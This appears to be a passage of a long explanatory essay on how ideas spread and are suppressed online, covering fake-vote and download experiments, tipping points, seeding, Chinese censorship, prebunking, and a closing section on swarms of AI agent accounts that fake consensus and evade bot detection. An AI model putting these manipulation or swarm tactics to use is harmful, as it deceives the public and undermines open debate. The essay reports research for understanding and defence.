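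A government trying to stop its opponents' ideas does not choose the messages, so it still faces false alarms. A simulation would reduce them only if it assigned some hostile messages a clearly higher chance of spreading widely than others.

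## Making an idea spread without forecasting it

A campaign that promotes its own message can watch how it spreads and respond, so it may not need to predict the outcome. Similarly, a person can balance a broom on one hand without being able to predict which way it will tip.

Suppose a campaign wants 1,000 posts to carry its message. Each post it publishes starts a cascade, and R is 0.9, so the average cascade has 10 posts, with a standard deviation of 30. If the campaign publishes 100 posts at once, the total will average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300, so 700 or 1,300 would be no surprise. If it publishes one post at a time, waits for each cascade to end and stops when the total reaches 1,000, it will always reach its target and overshoot by only about 50 on average. This takes longer, and the uncertainty moves to the number of posts the campaign has to publish, which averages about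 105 with a standard deviation of about 30.

The sensitivity to early events that makes spread hard to forecast may also help such a campaign. In the first political experiment of Macy and colleagues, the first ten answers strongly affected the later ones, so anyone who had supplied those ten might have influenced hundreds of others. But a campaign can exploit this sensitivity only if early support reliably attracts more support. Small disturbances also change the weather, yet nobody can use them to steer a storm, because nobody knows which way a given disturbance would send it.

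### A false chart

The Music Lab had shown that download counts affect which songs people choose. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) used the same kind of website, with 12,207 participants, to test whether false counts could make an unpopular song popular. In two of the worlds, they let true download counts build up for 48 unknown songs and then reversed the ranking once. The most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on.

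For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The swap also made popularity a poorer match for the songs' appeal. Visitors downloaded fewer songs in total, probably because the songs at the top of the list were the ones they liked least. Whoever runs a chart can therefore lose downloads by falsifying it. Salganik and Watts describe their results as partial and speculative.

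Van de Rijt later reanalysed the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped places. In 20 of them, the swap had favoured the song that listeners liked less. In all 20, the better-liked song then gained ground on its rival, and in most it got more downloads after the swap than its rival. Among the second half of visitors, the former number one beat the former last-placed song by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other, even though the swap had put it at the bottom of a long list.

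The two analyses are compatible. A song with a falsely high count could do much better than it would have with its true count and still lose ground to the song it had displaced. The experiment ended while the false leads were still shrinking, so nobody knows how many would have lasted. Van de Rijt concludes that a powerful actor could not manufacture consent simply by broadcasting a position and relying on social influence to spread it, but might still benefit from a temporary false lead. Such a lead may be enough for an actor who needs popularity on a particular date, such as polling day.

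Swapping a whole chart also requires control of the website. Outsiders can only give smaller pushes, such as a vote, a donation or a signature.

### One early vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the smallest of these pushes on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one fake upvote, one fake downvote or neither.

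A fake positive vote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. These comments were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating, according to *Views you can use?* (Dizikes, 2013), an account of the study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The effect appeared for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those about economics, IT, general news or "fun".

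Fake negative votes made later readers more likely to vote a comment down, but increased positive votes even more, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review that covers the experiment. The final rating was slightly higher than without the fake vote, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), a blog post about the study, Taylor writes that some people followed the negative vote and others corrected it, so the two reactions cancelled out.

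This difference depends on the website. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, their program picked a new post and voted it up, voted it down or left it alone, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with comments. Four days later they recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

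| Fake vote | 93,019 posts | 96,486 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Average score 11% higher | No clear change in the average |
| Negative | Average score 5% lower | Average score 37% lower |

A fake positive vote also raised a post's chance of scoring 2,000 or more by about 25%, and a fake negative vote cut a comment's chance of doing so by 47%.

One likely reason the results differ is that the sites ordered comments differently. Reddit ranks them by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a negative vote moves a comment down to where few people see it and correct the vote. The site in the 2013 experiment ordered comments by time. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the same intervention can fail on one platform and succeed on another, and a change to a platform's ranking can reverse the result.

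These effects are large for a single vote, and on Reddit the researchers needed only a program that voted. But a small chance is still small after a 25% increase. If one post in 1,000 would have scored 2,000 points without the extra vote, about 1.25 in 1,000 would with it.

### Donations and signatures

Larger pushes do not have proportionally larger effects. In experiments published in 2014, van de Rijt and others took projects with no donations on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and gave each one none, one or four. Projects given four went on to attract 8.16 times as many donations as those given none, but only 1.91 times as many as those given one, and the second difference was not statistically significant. The experimental donations did not increase the number of projects that reached their funding goal. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a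 University College London release about the work, quotes the co-author Soong Moon Kang as concluding that help need not be large or costly, since the initial boost matters most.

Adding signatures to a petition has less effect. The same researchers added signatures to 200 petitions on Change.org and found no significant effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 petitions and a wider range of planted signatures. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* reports that planting more signatures led more people to sign, but that the effect was small. In an earlier laboratory study that van de Rijt reanalysed, people were 67% likely to sign a petition that showed more than a million signatures and 62% likely to sign one that showed fewer than 100. A campaign that forged a million signatures would therefore persuade only about one extra visitor in 20.

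False unanimity is also fragile. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several of the experimenter's helpers had given the same obviously wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Someone who wants a false claim to look universally accepted must therefore also keep out dissenters.

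Controlling what people see is much more effective. In van de Rijt's experiment with online workers, false leads survived only when participants saw the options in proportion to their popularity, and then on two of the seven questions. On a question about environmental proposals, 31% of people preferred the less popular option when they saw no counts, and 55% chose it when their exposure to the options depended on popularity. On a question about which of two film stars should be president, the share rose from 40% to 54%.

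### How large a committed minority must be

A vote or donation happens once, and the crowd can then correct for its influence. People who persistently promote an idea and never change their minds may have a more lasting effect.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how many such people it takes to change an established habit. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then introduced a committed minority of helpers who always typed the same alternative name.

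The outcome depended on the minority's share of the group. In the five groups where it was 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it by the end. Two groups of the same size differed by only one helper, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra helper.

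A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose people remember their last 12 encounters and use whichever name was more common in them. If 15% of the group are committed to the new name, anyone else has only a 0.07% chance that at least seven of those 12 partners used it. If 25% are committed, the chance is 1.4%, about 20 times as high. Each member who switches makes the new name more common, which makes others more likely to switch. Centola and colleagues calculate that in very large groups the tipping point approaches 24.3%.

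They stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. Earlier theories and observations had suggested anything from 10% to 40%. A 2026 modelling paper, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, puts the typical threshold at 20 to 30%, varying with people's memory and the structure of their network. In the simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, nothing spread when less than 19% of the population was committed, and ideas spread quickly above 25%. Between those levels, the speed depended on how many people were inclined to try new things.

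An actor can use such a threshold without forecasting, by adding supporters until the group tips. But to make up a quarter of a forum alongside 3,000 active members, it would have to plant 1,000 accounts, or one for every three real people. A small community would require fewer, and using AI to run accounts that fake popularity may make the effort cheaper. Centola and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to governments that plant commenters in online discussions, as China does.

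The experiment is weaker evidence about beliefs than about habits. It rewarded people for matching their partners, as greetings and technical standards do, and nobody was attached to the old name. People who disagree about abortion don't lose money when they meet someone with the opposite view. The researchers modelled a bias towards the old convention and found that the minority needed to be only slightly larger to overturn it, but they did not test this on people.

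Politics usually has more than one committed group. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, a modelling study from 2012, found that a committed group can suddenly tip a network only if its rival's committed share is below a critical level. Above that level, each addition to the group brings only a small, gradual gain. In this model, when both sides of a debate already have many loyal supporters, neither is likely to win by adding a few more.

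### Choosing whom to reach first

If a campaign can start with only a few people, it seems sensible to start with the best connected. Finding them usually requires a map of who knows whom, but a campaign can find better-connected people without one by picking people at random and asking each for a friend. This works because people's friends have more friends than they do, on average. In a village of five where one person knows the other four, who know nobody else, a villager picked at random has 1.6 friends on average. A friend named by that villager has 3.4 on average, because four times out of five the friend is the one who knows everyone.

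Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, compared two ways of choosing which households to counsel in 176 isolated villages in Honduras, with 24,702 participants. Health workers gave the chosen households 22 months of counselling on topics such as newborn care. In some villages the researchers picked households at random, and in others they picked friends of random households. They also varied the share of households picked. When they picked friends, fewer households needed counselling for the whole village to reach a given level of improvement. The effects extended as far as friends of friends.

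Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour. Only 18 of the 117 outcomes the researchers measured showed a significant effect on households that had received no counselling. The programme was also beneficial and included monthly home visits, which are a much stronger push than a post or an advertisement.

Other trials have had mixed results, and some found that starting with well-connected people worked no better than starting with random ones. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) offer an explanation in *The Influence “Paradox”*. They simulated groups of 100 people, with seven contacts each on average, who adopted a behaviour once 15% of their contacts had. The ten best-connected people adopted it first. When contacts were spread randomly, everyone eventually adopted it, but when most ties ran through a few hubs, only slightly more than half did. The people around a hub have few ties to each other,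 so they cannot give each other the repeated encouragement that a difficult change requires.

The researchers found a similar pattern in an earlier Honduran trial. Among villages where the trial had started with the best-connected people, fewer people took up chlorine for purifying water if the village's ties were more concentrated. Vitamin uptake did not show this decline. Hsiao and Christakis infer from chlorine's lower uptake that it was the harder habit to adopt, and the comparison covers only nine villages for each product.

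Even weak advertising may make it irrelevant who hears of an idea first. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential*, simulated networks in which people could learn of an innovation only from their contacts. In a network of 1,000 people, the innovation reached half of them more than twice as fast when it started with the most central person as with a random one. They then gave everyone a small chance of hearing about it from outside, as through the mass media. The advantage collapsed when this outside influence was only 0.26% of the strength needed to reach everyone within 100 steps in half of the runs, and it almost vanished above 3%. They expect the most central person to matter mainly when something can spread only through contacts, as with a sexually transmitted disease or a clandestine organisation. A public message nearly always gets some outside exposure. The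 advantage of starting with several central people was smaller to begin with, but advertising reduced it less.

Another alternative is to start with more people. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, studied a standard model in which each person who adopts an idea has one chance to pass it to each contact. They found that either a slightly larger group picked at random spreads the idea further than the best possible smaller group, or even the best group does not spread it far. According to Stanford GSB's *Are Influencers Overrated?*, seven random people may reach roughly as many others as five ideally chosen ones.

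Suppose, as a simplification, that a message can travel freely through one connected part of a network, containing 40% of its members, and dies out everywhere else. A campaign with a complete map of the network will start inside that part. A campaign that picks seven people at random has about a 97% chance of including someone in it, because the chance that all seven are outside is 0.6⁷, or about 3%.

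*Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) points out that the result is an average over random networks and covers only large cascades. It therefore applies less well to a particular small group, where choosing the right person may matter a lot. The mathematics also covers only simple contagion.

A campaign can also contact its chosen recipients in stages instead of all at once. *Probing Limits of Information Spread with Sequential Seeding* (2018) studied this approach. If the idea stops spreading, a new recipient can revive it. The campaign does not waste effort on people the idea would have reached anyway, and it does not have to know in advance where the idea will stall.

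### Many attempts

A campaign that cannot tell which of its messages will succeed can release a large number of them. If each has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and 300 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the campaign has a 95% chance of at least one success. It would need only 239 attempts if it raised the chance of each from 1% to 1.25%, the same 25% increase that one fake vote gave to a Reddit post's chance of a very high score. The campaign can also save money by releasing many versions cheaply and promoting only those that start fast. In the Facebook study by Cheng and colleagues, a model given data on the first shares of ten copies of a photo picked the most successful copy about half the time.

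But attempts are rarely independent, and fairly modest links between them make at least one success much less likely. The table shows the chance of at least one success under four sets of conditions. In each, the first attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, on average.

| Conditions | 300 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The attempts are independent | 95% | 100% |
| There is a 50% chance that the public is receptive, in which case each attempt has a 2% chance; otherwise all fail | 50% | 50% |
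| The audience tires, so each attempt's chance is 1% smaller than the last one's (1%, 0.99%, 0.98% and so on) | 61% | 63% |
| Each attempt also has a 1% chance of exposing the campaign, which ends it | 50% | 50% |

The shared luck in the second row can come from the news or a platform's ranking, as it can for many posts carrying one narrative. It can also come from the sender, if all the messages come from one account that people no longer trust. Messages from a single AI model may share weaknesses. Three hundred versions of one claim also share the appeal of the claim itself, so if people find it absurd, better wording will rarely make it spread.

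Attempts also compete with each other for attention. A user who sees ten posts from the same campaign in a day is less likely to share the eleventh. If several campaigns follow the same strategy, they also crowd each other out, and each message is less likely to succeed.

The calculation gives the chance that at least one message succeeds, but does not identify which one. That is enough for a record company that releases 300 songs and does not mind which becomes a hit. But a government that wants people to believe a particular account of a massacre has only one idea to promote, however many posts it writes, and the success of another idea would not make up for its failure.

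## Stopping an idea early

Keeping a massacre secret is harder for a government than getting people to believe its account of it. The government can publish many posts promoting its account and let most of them fail, but one photograph that gets through may be enough to reveal the massacre.

Suppose an idea circulates in n independent versions, and a censor stops each one with probability s. The chance of stopping all of them is sⁿ.

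| Chance of stopping each version | 1 version | 10 versions | 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A censor who stops each of ten posts 90% of the time has a 65% chance of missing at least one, the same chance a campaign has of at least one success in ten posts that each fail 90% of the time.

The table understates the censor's usual chances, because a missed post matters only if it then spreads. If one missed post in five spreads, each version has a 2% chance of escaping and spreading, and the censor contains all ten 82% of the time. A filter also tends to make the same errors on similar versions. If all ten contain the same banned name, one rule catches them all, and if all ten use a pun that the filter has never seen, they all get through. If the filter still catches 90% of versions on average, this overlap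 raises the chance of stopping all ten from 35% to as much as 90%. The critics therefore do best when their versions differ as much as possible.

A censor can also limit an idea's reach without blocking it completely. If a platform hides a fifth of all shares from everybody, R falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the average cascade shrinks from 10 posts to 3.6. Even an idea with an R of 1.5, which would otherwise keep growing, starts to die out once the platform hides more than a third of its shares. The censor has to control the channel, but the filter can miss some shares.

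### What Chinese censors removed

The best evidence on how a government stops ideas comes from China. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded each post before censors could remove it, then checked repeatedly whether it was still online. From 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, they analysed a random sample of 127,283.

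Censors removed about 13% of posts on average. For three news stories the researchers tracked closely, most deletions came within 24 hours, though a few came more than five days later. A topic's political sensitivity was a poor predictor of deletion. Censors removed 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive in advance, and 16 to 17% of posts on the others.

Sudden surges of discussion were a much better guide to what censors removed. The researchers found 87 surges and identified the event behind each. When the event involved a protest, or people who had organised one before, censors removed a larger share of posts during the surge than outside it, by 27 percentage points on average. Surges about government policy and other news brought no increase.

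Censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side, whether for or against the state, in three surges of posts about protests, bombings and the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei. They removed about 10% in three surges about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. They also deleted a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it had drawn crowds of panic buyers to shops in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

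Most of this censorship was a fast reaction. King and colleagues think the censors noticed a surge, worked out which event had caused it, and then deleted almost every post about that event, largely by hand. The rule relies on a crude forecast, that talk about crowds tends to produce more crowds, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which post will become popular. The researchers suspect that censors sometimes got a secret warning, for example that the police were about to arrest a dissident. In those cases the government could predict the surge because its own action would cause it.

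The study could not include posts that automatic filters blocked before publication or posts that people decided not to write. If Chinese censorship was preemptive in 2011, most of the preemption happened through this filtering and self-censorship.

### Changing the subject

Users notice when posts are deleted, but a government can instead fill the discussion with something else. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) studies the "50-cent party", people long suspected of being paid by the government to post as ordinary citizens. The researchers used leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district, Zhanggong, which contained nearly 44,000 such posts. They found that the writers avoided arguing with critics, although most observers had believed that they argued the government's case. The writers changed the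 subject and praised the country and the Communist Party's revolutionary history. According to Privacy International, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates as many as 448 million comments a year.

That total is rough because it extrapolates from a single district. The timing of the posts is better evidence. They came in bursts, some around events that might have led to protests, which again suggests that the government was reacting to events. The study shows what the government tried to do, but it did not measure whether readers were distracted.

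### How much warning public posts give

Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, tested whether a government could predict protests. They used 13.2 billion Weibo posts, which they estimate to be about 95% of everything published there from 2009 to 2013. They compared the posts with a list of large protests, strikes and riots that Radio Free Asia reported.

On the day before a strike, users in the same prefecture (a city and its surroundings) published an average of 48 posts containing strike-related words, compared with 2.5 on a day without a strike. As a check, the researchers looked at coal mine accidents, which nobody can announce beforehand, and found no rise in posts the day before.

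They then tried a simple alarm that went off whenever anybody in a prefecture used one of the keywords. A day ahead, it caught 115 of 130 strikes and 42 of 43 anti-Japanese demonstrations. But the strike alarm went off on 30% of all days across prefectures, so an alarm that went off equally often at random would have caught about 39 strikes. Only about one in 900 strike alarms came before a strike on the list.

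These false alarms did little harm, because the only response was to read some short posts. The researchers took two hours to read all the strike posts from the 100 busiest days, and found 23 strikes from their list and 14 others. They estimate that reading the posts from every flagged day over three years would take 2,080 hours, about a year's work for one person.

The result is more impressive as a way of detecting events already under way than as a forecast. In a random sample of 1,000 posts with strike-related words, 178 described a strike in progress and five announced one. The researchers tested the alarm only on strikes and anti-Japanese demonstrations, because censors interfere less with posts about them. There may be much less warning before riots.

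Knowing the date of a protest can be enough for officials to act against it in advance. In the spring of 2013, people in Chengdu called on Weibo for a demonstration against a chemical plant on Saturday 4 May. The city government declared that Saturday and Sunday working days and required students to be in school. A few hundred people turned up, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. The two cities differ in other ways, so the difference in turnout doesn't show how much the order achieved. The officials also didn't have to predict the protest, because the organisers had published the date.

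### What AI had changed by 2026

King and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no automated method came near the accuracy of human censors. But deletion was often slow. A study cited by Qin and colleagues found that 30% of deletions on Weibo came within half an hour and 90% within a day. If Weibo posts reached their readers as quickly as tweets do, many were deleted after most of those readers had seen them.

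AI has largely removed that delay for recognisable content. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes systems that scan text, images and video and delete banned material within seconds. Baidu, the Chinese search company, sells a product that checks posts before distribution. It withholds flagged items, slows the spread of borderline ones and keeps a risk score for repeat offenders. Platforms also rank unwelcome posts lower without deleting them, which users find harder to notice than deletion. Much of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, which are good evidence of what they sell but weak evidence of its accuracy.

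In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that discussion of the topic surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One user then sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and the colleague never received it. The filter blocked that message before it was delivered, but it apparently began to cover the subject only after the surge.

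Two other cases followed the same sequence. After a light aircraft hit Beijing's tallest skyscraper in 2026, every mention of the crash disappeared from popular apps, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). When the doctor Li Wenliang, whom police had punished for warning about COVID-19, died in February 2020, a private monitoring firm began drafting a report within hours. ChinaFile's *Message Control* notes that the firm had already been tracking Li's name for several days. In all three cases, the fast reaction came after an event had made the danger obvious.

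Some products on sale promise more. Ryan and colleagues describe Eefung's "Eagle Strike Early Detection System", which offers round-the-clock warnings about opinion on social networks. AsiaNews (2026) reports a patent for software that would use microphones, cameras and official reports to warn the police of "potential mass incidents". The software would look for abnormal gatherings, so it would forecast little more than what a crowd will do next, and a patent does not prove that it works.

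People still judge the difficult cases, such as satire and coded speech, and their decisions become training data for the software. Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and an ability to spot online trends. The most common salary, 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), is low enough that companies can afford many reviewers.

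Repression also silences people, which leaves the software with less to learn from. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which accuracy fell as repression increased, most of all during political crises, when the government needs the system most.

Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) reports that adding more censored data to Yang's model made almost no difference, but adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers improved it significantly. Law is more doubtful that foreign data help, because people on Chinese platforms use slang and allusions that rarely appear abroad. Both views could be right if foreign data restore only part of the accuracy lost to censorship. Law advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly so that censors do not learn their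 coded language.

### Backlash

Censorship can lead people to the information it is meant to hide. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that the block led millions of people to get virtual private networks (VPNs), software that bypasses the national firewall. Many Instagram users only wanted to get back to their photographs, but the software also gave them access to every other blocked site. Users who had shown no interest in politics joined Twitter, followed Chinese activists and read banned Wikipedia pages.

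Punishing authors can backfire. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, analysed more than 300 million tweets and found that prominent Saudis became quieter after the state imprisoned them, but their followers criticised the royal family more.

These cases involve something that people already knew and valued. People can't miss an idea that never reached them, so blocking an idea very early should provoke less anger than blocking a popular app. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers gave students in Beijing free tools for getting round the firewall. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Students developed a lasting interest in foreign news only after the researchers encouraged them to read it for a while. If the public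 isn't looking for the missing information, a censor may face no backlash for years.

Physical controls are more visible. During the pandemic, Chinese cities used an app that gave each resident a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine them to their home. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how officials in Henan reportedly turned codes red in 2022 to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Anger over such arbitrary restrictions fed the demonstrations of November 2022, when people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for a filter to detect. The government soon lifted most of its COVID restrictions, then detained some of the participants.

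PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* stresses that this movement grew over months despite heavy online censorship. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found the same on a larger scale. They used Weibo's rapid growth to separate its influence from other links between cities, and concluded that it had a sizeable effect on how protests and strikes spread from place to place between 2009 and 2017. After 37 years of state suppression, discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre was stronger online in 2026 than ever before, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026).

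ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control* describes evidence on the other side, from research on facial recognition. Local governments in China bought more of the technology after unrest, and the researchers conclude that it helped to suppress later dissent. But facial recognition works on people in the street, so the research provides little evidence about control over ideas.

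Nobody knows how often suppression backfires. The well-known examples became famous because suppression failed, and researchers can't count the rumours that censors successfully stopped.

### Warning people first

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or manipulative technique before they encounter it. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, who argued around 1960 that a weakened dose of an argument, together with a rebuttal, could protect people as a vaccine does. Researchers therefore also call it inoculation.

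In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues asked 2,167 Americans what share of climate scientists believe that humans are causing global warming. Reading that 97% do raised people's estimates by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when participants then saw a misleading petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed. A short general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about 6.5 points of the gain, and a detailed rebuttal of the petition preserved about 13.

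The detailed warning worked twice as well, but it required knowing which claim was coming. Teaching people to recognise a technique, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, avoids that problem. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about such techniques and ran two as YouTube advertisements (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Within a day, viewers and a comparison group could answer one question asking which technique a sample post used. Among 22,632 people, those who had seen a video did about 5% better. Each view cost about five cents, so a platform or a government could reach millions of people.

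Learning to recognise a manipulation technique doesn't necessarily help people identify false claims. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on one of these videos. The video helped people spot emotional manipulation, but it made them better at telling true headlines from false ones only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with online games that teach the same skills and concluded that the games mostly made players more suspicious of all news, including true news.

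The protection also fades. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect of one such game lasted at least three months when players took regular tests, probably because each test refreshed the lesson. Without the repeated tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. A 2025 study by the same group, with more than 11,000 participants, found that the effects of written and video warnings could last a month, the effect of the game wore off sooner, and reminders made the protection last longer.

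AI can write warnings about specific rumours quickly. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, had a language model write warnings against common myths about American elections. In an experiment with about 4,300 voters, the warnings reduced belief in the myths for at least a week. The myths were already well known, so the experiment shows that a model can quickly write a good warning once someone has noticed a rumour. This ability doesn't help anyone predict which rumour will come next.

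### A government speaks first

The best-known attempt by governments to discredit a story before its release preceded Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. From late 2021, the United States and Britain published intelligence about Russian plans unusually often. In January, American officials said Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage an attack it could blame on Ukraine. On 3 February, they said Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, using corpses and actors playing mourners.

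The officials published no evidence for the film. Reporters at the State Department, remembering the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, challenged them over this. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained in late January that the warnings were causing panic. The public could check the warnings only as events unfolded. On 18 February, the leaders of the two Russian-backed regions announced an emergency evacuation in videos whose file data showed that they had been recorded two days earlier. Separatists later published pictures of a supposed Ukrainian roadside bomb, but experts consulted by the investigative group Bellingcat concluded that a victim's skull had been cut open in an autopsy before the explosion.

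Journalists who had heard the warnings were ready to look for such signs, and the invasion confirmed their central claim. The warnings didn't prevent the war, though, and nobody knows how many more people in Europe or America would have believed the Russian pretexts without them. The elaborate film that officials had described never appeared in that form. Russia may have dropped it because of the announcement, or the film may never have got beyond a proposal.

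The United States also did not need to predict what would become popular, because its spies had apparently learned what Russia was preparing to say. Spying is a far more reliable way to get advance warning than any of the forecasting systems, but it works only against an opponent who plans in secret and has been infiltrated. It would not have helped against the salt rumour, which nobody planned.

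### Forecasts that nobody can check

As the missing film shows, nobody can see what a suppressed idea would have done, and this leaves the censor's forecasts unchecked.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 ideas as dangerous, the censor blocks them all, and none spreads. The result would look the same whether 500 of them would otherwise have spread or only five.

Retraining the system on its own results makes the problem worse. If the software treats the tiny reach of a blocked idea as its natural reach, it learns that ideas of this kind are harmless and doesn't block the next one. If it instead counts every blocked idea as a confirmed threat, it becomes more certain with each decision, including the wrong ones. Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that change what they predict *performative*.

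A censor that flags 1,000 ideas could test its predictions by leaving 100 of them alone, chosen at random. If 20 of those spread, it could estimate that about 20% of flagged ideas would spread if left alone, give or take 8 percentage points. Blocking the other 900 would then have stopped about 180 from spreading and been unnecessary for about 720. But the test would also have let 20 ideas spread that the censor could have blocked.

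A platform that wants to limit spam can easily accept that risk, but a government that fears one idea could set off unrest cannot. Nobody in the system has much reason to propose the test either. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that local officials may exaggerate threats to look vigilant or hide them to look competent, and that the firms selling the software tend to overstate its reliability.

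Censors get some feedback even without a test. They can count how many people try to post a blocked phrase and watch how a story spreads on foreign platforms. They can also wait to see how fast a discussion grows at first, which is the best available clue to how far it will spread. In 2011, censors often left a post online for hours, which was long enough to see that growth, but software that deletes a post within seconds removes the clue.

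Leaving posts up can also help a government identify corrupt officials. Qin and colleagues studied 200 Chinese officials who faced corruption charges. At least two months before the first action against them, 67 had already appeared in posts that also mentioned corruption. Even a partial list of suspects is valuable to a central government that distrusts reports from its provinces, and the government would lose that list if it silenced the people who complain.

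## What AI adds for outsiders, platforms and governments

The Chinese government can have a post removed from Weibo, but on X it has to compete for attention like anybody else. AI has changed its work on the two platforms in different ways. Outsiders, meaning actors who depend on channels that somebody else controls, can now write messages, run accounts and hold conversations far more cheaply. Platforms and the makers of AI assistants already control their channels, and AI lets them judge the meaning of each post or question as it arrives.

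### Swarms of AI accounts

The best-known account of what outsiders could gain from AI is a paper on AI swarms by Schroeder and colleagues in *Science* (January 2026). They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little supervision and can work on several platforms. Investigators caught older bots, which mostly repeated similar messages on a schedule, by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents that behave differently from each other would be harder to find.

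The main fear is false consensus. A swarm could post the same claim in many unconnected communities, in the style of each, so that support seems to come from all sides. People may then accept the claim because their peers appear to. The experiments with fake votes and false download counts suggest this can work, although the effect varied between sites and crowds often corrected a false lead. Unlike a single fake vote, a swarm could keep posting after the crowd began to correct it.

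Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they expect. They consider it established that language models write persuasive text in large quantities and have changed firmly held beliefs in the laboratory. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of little-visited websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. None of these cases meets the full definition of a swarm.

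The remaining harms are projections. Swarms might test wording in millions of small experiments, settle in communities for years, drive critics out of public life, or create so much doubt about elections that people accept postponing them. Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave.

Schroeder and colleagues' main example of an older campaign is the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which relied on human staff. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and they blame part of its weakness on the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI reduces. But producing more posts would not by itself have reached the other 99% of users.

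### What exposed campaigns achieved

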